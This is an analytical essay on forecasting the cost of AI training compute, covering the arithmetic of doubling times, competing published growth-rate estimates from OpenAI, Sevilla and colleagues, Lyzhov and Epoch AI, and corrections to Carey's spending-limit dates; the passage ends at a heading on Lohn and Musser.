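# Forecasting the cost of AI training compute, and why extrapolating a doubling time is fragile

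## Training compute, what it costs, and the arithmetic of doubling times

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an AI model. For the largest models, it has grown exponentially since about 2012. Lohn and Musser (2022) report in *AI and Compute* that one of the biggest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition system that had made this kind of AI popular eight years earlier. Computation costs money, so this growth raises the question of how expensive training will become and when people will stop paying for it. Forecasters have often answered by measuring how fast compute doubled in the past and assuming that it will keep doubling at that pace. This calculation is easy, but its result is very sensitive to the growth rate, because an error in the rate compounds every year.

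Four works have studied the growth in training compute for different purposes. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, measured past growth by estimating the compute used to train 123 milestone systems and fitting growth rates to the estimates. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how many years the growth could last before the largest experiment cost more than a rich company, or the US government, would spend. Lohn and Musser asked when the trend must break, considering chip supply and the difficulty of running very many chips together as well as cost. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, projected over decades how much compute the biggest spender could afford, to estimate when transformative AI (TAI, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) might arrive.

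So the four can be shown wrong in different ways. Better data on old models could correct the rates that Sevilla and colleagues fitted, but nothing developers did after 2022 could. Carey stresses that his dates are upper bounds and that the trend may halt sooner, so an early slowdown would not count against him, but growth at the old pace past his limit would. Cotra's projection can turn out too high or too low in any year.

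### What a training run is and why it has grown

The models discussed here are neural networks, which compute their output through many multiplications and additions using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers feed examples through the network, compare its output with the right answer (for a language model, the next word of a text), and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this process over billions or trillions of words for a large language model.

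Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine performs per second, though many publications write "FLOPS" for both the total and the speed. A petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Lohn and Musser estimate that a standard laptop would need about a year to do that much. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take the fastest supercomputer of 2021 over a week.

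Developers often leave the figure out of their papers, and outsiders then have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of a public database of AI models, describes how. Where the size of the model and of its training data are known, one can count operations. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word) that passes through the network, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back through the network to find the corrections costs twice as much again, so the total is 6:

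training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. Dividing its training compute of 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP by six times the parameter count implies a single pass over about 300 billion tokens.

The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by their running time and speed. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its image-generating model ImageGPT, trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Chips in a large cluster typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of their peak because they spend much of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent and gets 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

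These estimates are less precise than they look when plotted as points on a chart. Epoch AI gives its "confident" estimates a margin of error of a factor of 3 in either direction, and its "speculative" ones a factor of 31. It classes GPT-4's estimate as speculative because the details of the model's training are known only secondhand.

Training compute normally means the compute used in the final run alone, excluding earlier experiments and abandoned attempts. Carey estimated that the computation for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost about $10 million including preliminary experiments, and guessed that the final run accounted for around $3 million. It has also become less clear what counts as the final run. Pre-training, the long first stage on general data, used to take nearly all the compute, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1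 model in the later stage that taught it to reason, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service.

Developers have bought more compute because it has improved their models. Researchers found that a language model's error in predicting text falls by a predictable amount as training compute increases, a relationship described by what they call scaling laws. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to larger scale. The rest came largely from better methods, which let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to use these savings to train still larger models rather than to reduce spending. They report that training compute grew four to five times a year between 2018 and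 2024, with similar contributions from more chips, longer runs and faster chips.

### From operations to dollars

A single identity connects compute with money:

cost = training compute ÷ price-performance

Price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar buys, measured in FLOP per dollar. Lohn and Musser give an example in which one petaFLOP/s-day cost about $450 at Google's cloud prices for the TPU v3, a chip designed for AI. That is 1.9 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and at that price GPT-3 would cost about $1.65 million to train. Lohn and Musser add that $4.6 million is probably more accurate, since they had chosen low prices and assumed that the chips ran at full speed throughout. Lower utilization alone could explain the difference, because at 36 percent of peak speed, which is ordinary for a large run, $1.65 million becomes $4.6 million. The estimate also depends on whether one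 counts the rent for the hardware, its full purchase price, or only the share of its value that the run uses up.

For forecasting, a constant error of this kind does less damage than one might fear. If every estimate is too low by the same factor, the starting point is wrong but the growth rate is right. The growth rate follows from taking logarithms of both sides of the identity, which turns the division into a subtraction:

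growth rate of cost = growth rate of compute − growth rate of price-performance

Rates here are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) subtracts the growth rate of price-performance, 0.12, from that of compute, 0.7, to get a cost growth rate of 0.58. It also estimates the dollar cost of each of 124 systems and fits a line to those costs, which gives a rate of 0.51. The two rates are close enough for describing the past, but over ten years the difference of 0.07 grows to 0.7 orders of magnitude, so one cost forecast is five times the other.

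### Converting growth rates

Authors state growth in three ways: as a doubling time, as a multiple per year, or in orders of magnitude per year. Take a doubling time of 6 months. A year holds two doublings, so the quantity grows 2 × 2 = 4 times a year, and the base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.60, so it grows by 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. For a doubling time of T months:

multiple per year = 2^(12/T)

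orders of magnitude per year = (12/T) × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3.61/T

| Doubling time | Multiple per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 | 1.06 | 42 billion times |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.60 | 1 million times |
| 10 months | 2.3 | 0.36 | 4,100 times |
| 24 months | 1.41 | 0.15 | 32 times |
| 30 months | 1.32 | 0.12 | 16 times |

Lohn and Musser extrapolated a doubling time of 3.4 months. The popular version of Moore's law has a doubling time of 24 months, and Epoch AI found that the price-performance of graphics chips doubled every 30 months.

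The growth rate of cost has to be calculated by subtracting the rates in the third column, because subtracting doubling times gives a meaningless result. If compute doubles every 6 months and price-performance doubles every 30, cost grows by 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, which is about threefold, and doubles every 7.5 months. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the growth in compute then comes from higher spending, and the rest comes from cheaper hardware.

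Carey's footnotes show how easy it is to confuse the units in this arithmetic. He correctly converts a doubling time of 3.5 months into 0.97 years per tenfold increase. But when he adjusts for the falling price of computation, he treats 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, which is actually 1.03. He therefore concludes that the cost of the largest experiment rises tenfold every 1.13 to 1.39 years, when his inputs give 1.05 to 1.28. This lengthens his time limits by 7 to 9 percent, but his argument still holds. The error is harmless only because 0.97 is close to 1. With a 6-month doubling time, the same confusion would mean using 1.66 tenfold increases per year instead of 0.60.

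### The straight line and what it takes to extend it

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth hugs the bottom for years and then shoots upward. If GPT-3 stood one meter high on such a chart, AlexNet would stand less than two thousandths of a millimeter above the axis. A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same height, so a quantity that multiplies by the same factor each year climbs by the same distance each year. In symbols:

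log(compute) = log(starting compute) + growth rate × years

This is the equation of a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. To forecast, one extends the line to a later year and reads off the value. The logarithmic scale makes the trend visible but also makes errors look small, so a point half an order of magnitude off the line is off by a factor of about three.

Epoch AI tested in hindsight how well a constant growth rate predicts training compute. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020 and multiplying by four each year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2 × 10^25. The same rate gives 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, against an estimate of 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra. That is a good match, but the fourfold rate came from data up to May 2024, which included both models. Data up to June 2020 would have supported a rate of 3.2 times a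 year for notable models in general, or 6.9 times a year for models among the ten largest at their release. Starting from GPT-3, those rates give about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, almost a factor of nine apart after less than three years. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 lies between them.

Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed each chip achieves, so on a logarithmic scale the slope of its trend line is the sum of the slopes for those three factors. If the three contributed equally to a year of fourfold growth, each rose by about 59 percent. If runs then stop getting longer, because no developer wants to wait several years for a model, the number of chips and the speed of each would both have to double every year to keep the line straight. Anyone who extends the line assumes that all three factors will keep growing at their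 current pace, or that whenever one slows, another will speed up by just enough to compensate.

More chips require factories to make them, buildings to hold them and power to run them, and larger investments take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the lead time at about half a year for a developer buying $30 million to $1 billion of chips, and at two to three years for a very large data center or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion. Someone must also be willing to pay, and a budget that has tripled each year from $1 million will be harder to keep tripling at $100 billion.

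Carey knew this, as did Lohn and Musser, and they extended the trend line to find the point where training would require impossible sums of money. Cotra instead multiplied three quantities, according to a review of her model in *Transformative AI and Compute*: the computation a dollar buys, the dollars someone will spend, and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a given level of performance requires. She assumed that each would improve exponentially for a time and then level off, so her projected growth slows over the decades.

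## Estimating the growth rate from past training runs

Extending a trend line requires a slope, and researchers have estimated it in much the same way since 2018. They choose a set of past models, estimate the training compute of each, plot the logarithm of that compute against the publication date, and fit a straight line through the points. The usual fitting method, least squares, selects the line whose squared vertical distances from the points have the smallest total. Its slope is

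slope = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ is the publication date of model i in years, yᵢ is the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, and a bar marks the average over all models. Dividing 3.61 by the slope gives the doubling time in months.

The term (tᵢ − t̄) gives the earliest and latest models the most weight, so a wrong estimate for one of them changes the slope far more than the same error for a model in the middle of the period, where it has little effect. The slope also depends on which models are in the sample, and that choice has caused more disagreement than the arithmetic.

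### Fifteen systems and a doubling time of 3.4 months

Amodei and Hernandez published the estimate that started the discussion in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), which later writers usually call "AI and Compute". They picked 15 fairly well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Along their fitted line, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. AlphaGo Zero (2017) used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet (2012). The post originally gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure Carey used, and AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* keeps that wording.

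Amodei and Hernandez counted operations where they could and otherwise estimated compute from chip time, usually assuming that graphics chips (GPUs) ran at a third of their peak speed. For some systems they did both as a check. The two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days for AlexNet, and 22 and 31 for Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that used one network to design others. They aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, but some estimates needed rougher guesses. They had the training time for a research version of Google's translation system, and estimated that the production version needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. They multiplied the research version's compute by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, and got 79 petaFLOP/s-days.

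Random errors of this size would barely change the slope of a line that climbs more than five orders of magnitude, but the choice of systems matters more. The sample includes DQN, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned to play video games, even though it used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet had a year earlier. Such a low point early in the period makes the line steeper. OpenAI left out the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, and put it on a separate list of important results that had needed little compute. The Transformer came out four months before AlphaGo Zero, which by OpenAI's estimates used almost 20,000 times as much compute. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore describes a hand-picked group of mostly large projects, and compute use in AI research in general could have been growing at quite a different rate.

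Using later estimates for the same systems also changes the doubling time. In its list of notable models, Epoch AI now puts AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, over 200 times less than the 2018 figure, without explaining the change. It may have excluded the games that the program played against itself to generate training data, which by Epoch AI's own account used most of the compute. The list includes 14 of the 15 systems, and a least-squares line through their listed values has a doubling time of about 4.6 months. Leaving out DQN as well lengthens it to 5.3 months.

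Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results on their chart used one to eight GPUs, and from 2014 to 2016 the large ones used 10 to 100. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon, but wrote that they could not tell from past trends how long it would last. In an addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. Its compute estimates for those older systems were intended only to be the right order of magnitude.

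### Did growth stop in 2018?

Three years after the OpenAI post, Lyzhov (2021) added newer systems to its chart in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* and concluded that the trend had ended at about the time OpenAI described it. The compute used for the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Taken literally, that increase implies a doubling time of more than four years, though Sevilla and colleagues summarize Lyzhov's finding more cautiously as "more than two years".

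The slowdown looks so severe partly because AlphaGo Zero used unusually large amounts of compute for its time. Lyzhov calculated that a model on OpenAI's trend line in spring 2021 would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's compute every 3.4 months until then gives about 3,500 times GPT-3's. The two figures agree only if AlphaGo Zero used about 35 times as much compute as the trend line predicted for its date. Growth measured from such a high starting point will look slow even if compute in the rest of the field keeps growing at the same rate.

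Lyzhov's conclusion also depended on the estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program from 2019. In the comments on Lyzhov's post, one reader cited an earlier calculation of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have put AlphaStar roughly on the trend. That calculation assumed 600 agents, each training for 14 days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Lyzhov used a later technical paper by DeepMind, counted 12 agents over 44 days, and got 2.0 × 10^23. Another reader then pointed out that Lyzhov had confused single chips with boards that hold several of them, and estimated 6 × 10^22. The highest of these estimates is 40 times the lowest, and whether growth had stalled by 2019 depended on which was right. Epoch AI now lists AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10^23.

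### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues tried to explain both results with a much larger sample. Each of their 123 milestone systems had to involve learning, report experimental results, and advance the state of the art. It also needed at least one mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or use in a notable product. Systems from 2020 onward had not had time to collect citations, so there the researchers relied on their own judgment. They then excluded five systems that had used exceptionally little compute for their time. Their main results are:

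| Period | Models | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

To get the intervals, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from their data, multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two, and refitted the line to each sample. Each interval spans the middle 95 percent of the resulting doubling times.

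The 5.7-month row seems to mix two calculations. It shows the regular-scale trend rising from 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP over twelve years, but at 5.7 months per doubling that growth would take only about five and a half. In a more detailed table, the regular-scale trend ends at 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 2022, with a similar doubling time of 5.6 months and a much narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months. The wide interval in the main table probably comes from a fit that stopped around 2016, but the central estimate is sound either way.

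They argue that ordinary systems have followed one trend since 2010, while a few companies started a second and far more expensive one with AlphaGo in late 2015. Amodei and Hernandez had drawn a single line from ordinary systems in 2012 to large-scale ones in 2017, so its slope included the jump between the two trends. Lyzhov had compared the biggest systems of 2017 with those of 2020, both after the jump, and so measured only the slower growth of the large-scale group.

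To test this, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data for OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero in December 2017. All 31 systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's result was not specific to the 15 systems it used. Excluding the large-scale systems raised the doubling time to 4.5 months, which closes only about half the gap to 5.7 months. The intervals overlap widely, so their explanation could still be right, but the comparison supports it less strongly than they suggest.

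In the same refit, compute for all models doubled every 3.7 months up to December 2017 and every 4.5 months afterward, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period. The overall growth rate is slower than in either part because the later trend line starts at 5 × 10^19 FLOP, one-twentieth of the level where the earlier line ends. A forecaster who fits only the recent years therefore gets a faster rate than one who fits the full decade of the same dataset.

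Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale models by looking at the chart, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their choice. They calculated how many standard deviations the logarithm of each system's compute lay above the average for systems published around the same time, and set the threshold at 0.76. They say that the choice was intuitive and that the data allow other interpretations. They count 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side of the division, a large number compared with the 16 in the group. The size of the group also varies between 15 and 20 across their tables.

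The exact threshold has little effect on the estimated growth rates. Lowering it from 0.76 to 0.54 expands the large-scale group from 20 models to 32 and lengthens its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But this does not show that there are two groups at all. Sevilla and colleagues also considered a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017. They preferred two trends because a single line at the old pace had failed to predict what came after 2017, and because spending on the largest projects had departed sharply from earlier practice. They write in their conclusion that they are not confident in the distinction.

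The two trends could not both have continued for long. In 2016 the large-scale line was over 1,000 times higher than the regular-scale line, but by early 2022 it was only 30 times higher. If the regular-scale models kept doubling every 5.7 months and the large-scale ones every 9.9, the lines would cross in about 2027, after which the large-scale models would be smaller than the regular-scale ones. Sevilla and colleagues thought that the slower growth of the large-scale group might be noise.

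### Record-setters and outliers

A forecast of the highest training cost could use only record-setters, meaning models that used more compute than any before them. Sevilla and colleagues examine these in an appendix but warn that a few outliers dominate the result. For the seven record-setters from 2016 to 2022, their table gives a fitted doubling time of 8.5 months, with an interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months, but the accompanying text gives one year.

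Most of the apparent slowdown comes from AlphaGo Zero and its sister program AlphaGo Master, both from October 2017. Sevilla and colleagues estimated their training compute to be so high that few systems in the next four years could set a record. Without them, the number of record-setters rises from seven to nine, because models that used less compute than these two now count. The doubling time falls to 7.5 months, close to the 7.2 months for record-setters from 2009 to 2016. On this evidence, compute growth for the largest models had hardly slowed.

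Samples for single fields can be even less informative. Sevilla and colleagues found fairly stable doubling times for image recognition (6.0 months) and language (4.8 months). Their central estimate for games was 4.5 months, but it came from 13 systems and the interval was wide enough to include shrinking compute. The last three systems in OpenAI's sample all played games, and points at the end of the period have the most influence on the slope.

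### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It also replaced the large-scale category with a simpler one, frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest at their release. It recommended summarizing recent growth as four to five times a year, but its results for separate groups varied more than that:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
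|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | After 2018 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models, with both | After 2018 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 | 7.0 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 | 3.7 months |
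| Ten largest language models at each date | After mid-2020 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 | 5.2 months |

The estimated growth rate is still either 3.3 or 4.2 times a year, depending on whether the two AlphaGo programs are included. Epoch AI preferred to exclude them because they spent most of their compute on simulated games and are not typical of modern AI. It also compared a single straight line with one that bends. For frontier models, the bent line, which shows growth slowing around 2018, fitted better in all 1,000 random resamplings, even after allowing for its extra parameters. For notable models in general, the bend did not reliably improve the fit.

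Training compute for language models grew more than ninefold a year while they were catching up with the largest systems in other fields, then slowed to about fivefold a year once they had caught up, around the release of GPT-3. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that something similar happened to the whole frontier before 2018. On this explanation, early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it, but beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters. This fits OpenAI's account of researchers going from a handful of GPUs to a hundred within a few years. If this explanation is right, the 3.4-month doubling time came from a catch-up phase that could happen only once.

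The estimate has changed little since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. This is a doubling time of 5.2 months. The frontier here means the five largest models at each date, and their compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 over the period.

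### When developers disclose nothing

The data are also now worst for the most recent models. Epoch AI's regression on 428 notable models since 2010 gives a growth rate of 4.7 times a year in its results table and 4.4 times in its headline. The regression can include only models with a compute estimate, and many of the most important ones have none. It includes no Anthropic model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and no Google large language model after Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024), and it omits GPT-5. Of the nine models dated June 2025 or later, seven used less than 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 had already exceeded in early 2023. If the large closed models drop out and the smaller open ones stay, the fitted line flattens even if growth at the frontier has not slowed.

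Following only the largest models avoids this problem but relies on fewer and less certain figures. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, it would have increased almost tenfold between July 2025 and December 2026, but outsiders cannot check whether it did unless developers disclose their figures.

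Forecasters also cannot assume that each new flagship model used more compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* attributes the drop in compute to the later training stage that improves reasoning, which OpenAI had been scaling up much faster than pre-training. Epoch AI expected this faster scaling to end within about a year, because the later stage would by then account for much of the total budget.

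If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI can sometimes estimate the training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute behind the new model's score. This works only if the developer's methods were about as efficient as those behind the models on the curve. If the developer has found a better training method, its model will score higher for the same compute, and the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also advises against using these estimates to study how performance depends on compute, since that would be circular.

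An error that affects all recent models in the same direction does not average out. If the estimates were accurate in 2020 but drifted to three times too high by 2026, measured growth of five times a year would correspond to true growth of 4.2 times. If they drifted to three times too low, true growth would be 6.0 times. With the 31-fold margin of Epoch AI's "speculative" estimates, true growth could be anywhere from 2.8 to 8.9 times a year. Either extreme would require nearly every recent estimate to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely, but Epoch AI's regression assumes there is no such bias.

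### Five years at each rate

A quantity with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(60/T) in five years. The published estimates then give:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI, 15 systems, 2012 to 2017 | 205,000 times |
| 5.2 months | Epoch AI, frontier language models since 2020 | 3,000 times |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models | 1,500 times |
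| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 67 times |

Even the correction of the doubling time from 3.5 to 3.4 months in OpenAI's post raises the implied five-year growth from 145,000-fold to 205,000-fold. For the large-scale models, the interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months corresponds to growth of between 220-fold and 11-fold, a range of about a factor of 20 from sampling error alone. But the 3.4-month and 9.9-month results differ by a factor of about 3,000, and most of that comes from the choice of models and years, which an interval calculated within one sample does not cover.

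A forecast of the cost of the most expensive training run should be based on frontier systems, and the years since 2018 are a better guide than the catch-up period before them. Those years suggest that training compute grows four to five times a year, or roughly 1,000-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. Carey's forecast and Lohn and Musser's both used the faster rate from OpenAI's 15 systems, either because they had no other rate or by choice.

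## Dividing a spending limit by the growth of cost

To turn OpenAI's growth rate into a date, Carey took the cost of the largest training run, chose a spending limit that nobody was likely to exceed, and worked out when the growing cost would reach it. Lohn and Musser did the same. The calculation takes only a line of algebra, but some inputs affect the date far more than others.

### Deriving the time to a limit

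Let C be the present cost of the largest run and L the spending limit, both in dollars. Training compute grows at a rate g, price-performance at a rate p and the limit itself at a rate h. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so a quantity that doubles every year has a rate of 0.69. After t years the cost is C × e^((g − p)t) and the limit is L × e^(ht). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the time T at which they meet:

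T = ln(L ÷ C) ÷ (g − p − h)

The numerator is the distance between the cost and the limit, and the denominator, the net rate, is how fast that distance shrinks. Base-10 logarithms also work if the rates are in orders of magnitude per year. For example, an increase from $10 million to $200 billion is a factor of 20,000, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, which takes 4.3 years at a net rate of 1 order of magnitude per year and 8.6 years at a net rate of 0.5.

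If the true limit is ten times higher than the forecaster assumed, the numerator grows by one order of magnitude, which delays the date by 1 ÷ (net rate) years, wherever the original limit stood. A tenfold error in the starting cost shifts the date by the same amount. An error in the net rate, however, scales the whole answer. If the true rate is half the assumed one, the cost takes twice as long to reach any limit. The net rate is also a difference between other rates, so a small error in one of them can be large relative to the net rate.

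| Net rate (orders of magnitude per year) | Time from $10 million to $200 billion | Delay if the limit is ten times higher | Delay if the net rate is 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.3 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| 0.5 | 8.6 years | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.2 | 21.5 years | 5 years | 21.5 years |
| 0.05 | 86 years | 20 years | Cost never reaches the limit |

As the net growth rate (the cost's growth rate minus the limit's) approaches zero, the time until the cost reaches the limit grows without bound. If the limit rises as fast as the cost, the cost never reaches it.

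Epoch AI used this formula in its 2023 study of training costs. It started from Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022 whose final training run it estimated at $3.27 million, and set the limit at 1 percent of US GDP in 2021, or $233 billion. The limit is 4.85 orders of magnitude above the starting cost. Cost reaches it in 2032 if growth is 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, the rate for all the systems in Epoch AI's data, and in 2047 if growth is 0.2, the rate for large-scale systems only. Both calculations use the same start and limit, so the 15-year difference comes entirely from the choice of which past systems to fit.

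Epoch AI's preferred forecast was 2040, with a 90 percent interval of 2033 to 2062. The interval extends 7 years before 2040 and 22 years after it because the calculation divides by an uncertain growth rate. If cost grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold increase takes 10 years, and at 0.3 it takes 3.3 years. The average of these times is 6.7 years, but a tenfold increase at the average rate of 0.2 takes only 5. Low rates add more years than high rates remove, so averaging the dates over plausible rates gives a later forecast than using the average rate. This probably explains why Epoch AI's simulated date was about a year later than its direct calculation.

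The growth of the limit, h, matters little when compute grows very fast. An economy growing 3 percent a year raises the limit by only 0.013 orders of magnitude a year, while a 3.4-month doubling time raises compute by 1.06. But at a net rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the same economic growth would delay Epoch AI's 2047 date by more than a year and a half.

### Carey's limits for companies and governments

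Carey started with AlphaGo Zero, at an estimated cost of $10 million. Carey had two pieces of evidence about the cost. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the program's hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects also used that hardware. Renting the chips at Google's public price would also have cost $35 million, and Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that, or around $3 million for the final run. Epoch AI later estimated that the final run cost $1.5 million.

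For the private sector, Carey set the limit at $20 billion, roughly the annual research and development budget of Amazon ($22.6 billion) or Google ($16.6 billion). For the US government, he chose $200 billion, about 1 percent of GDP. He justified this by comparison with the Manhattan Project, whose total cost over three years came to nearly 1 percent of GDP in 1945, and with NASA, whose budget peaked at about 0.5 percent in 1966. He kept both limits fixed in his calculation.

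He used two rates for the price of computation. Over the previous quarter-century it had fallen tenfold about every 4 years, but more recently only about every 12 years. These are 0.25 and 0.083 orders of magnitude a year. Subtracting them from the growth of compute should give the growth of cost:

- 1.032 − 0.083 = 0.949, so cost rises tenfold every 1.05 years
- 1.032 − 0.25 = 0.782, so cost rises tenfold every 1.28 years

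In his third footnote, Carey instead got 1.13 and 1.39 years, because he confused years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. The correction brings all his dates forward:

| | Carey's calculation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Cost reaches $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 years | 3.5 to 4.2 years |
| Cost reaches $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 years | 4.5 to 5.5 years |

Another of Carey's footnotes shows the mistake. He calculates that after 3.73 years, when companies reach their spending limit, the largest experiment will use 7,025 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If prices fall tenfold every 12 years, computation will cost about half as much by then, so the experiment will cost roughly 3,400 times $10 million, or $34 billion, which exceeds the supposed limit of $20 billion.

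The upper end of Carey's headline range of 3.5 to 10 years depends on an assumption that the headline omits. In his calculation, even the US government runs out of money after 6 years. He gets to 10 by supposing that specialized hardware makes computation 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the ordinary decline in prices. At 1.39 years per order of magnitude, this adds 4.2 years. With the corrected rates, it adds 3.8 years and the range becomes 3.5 to 9.3 years, or 3.5 to 5.5 without the thousandfold improvement.

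Carey also asked how large experiments could become before the money ran out. One of his milestones was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, with a median estimate of 6.6 million petaFLOP/s-days. By his figures, a company could afford 13 million, about twice that amount. With the rates corrected and the slower fall in prices, the limit is a little over 7 million, just above the milestone. The error matters more here than for the dates, because an extra three months of growth at this rate nearly doubles the size of the largest experiment.

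Carey's dates depend much less on the starting cost, that of AlphaGo Zero, because he thought costs were rising almost tenfold a year. Replacing his $10 million with Epoch AI's $1.5 million puts every spending limit 0.82 orders of magnitude farther away, which delays his dates by 10 to 13 months. At a net growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the same change would delay them by four years.

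His answer also depended little on hardware prices. For the government, it changes by only one year if prices fall tenfold every 12 years instead of every 4. But if compute doubles every 9.9 months, as Sevilla and colleagues found for large-scale models, the answer is 37 years with the faster fall in prices and 15 years with the slower one.

Shortly before Carey wrote, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee that he expected the compute trend to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology. Carey called this a bold prediction, because by his calculation companies would have dropped out by then and the government could continue for at most one more year. On the corrected figures, the government would reach its limit within half a year either side of the end of Brockman's five years.

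*On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, updated Carey's private-sector estimate to about two and a half more years. It argued that this was probably an upper bound, since a company would have to take the money from its other research and would be reluctant to. But it acknowledged in a footnote that Amazon and Google were both raising their total research budgets, which makes h positive in the formula. If the private limit had grown by 25 percent a year, the corrected range of 3.5 to 4.2 years would have become 3.9 to 4.8 years. The delay is again small because cost was growing so much faster than the limit.

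### Lohn and Musser's trend line and US GDP

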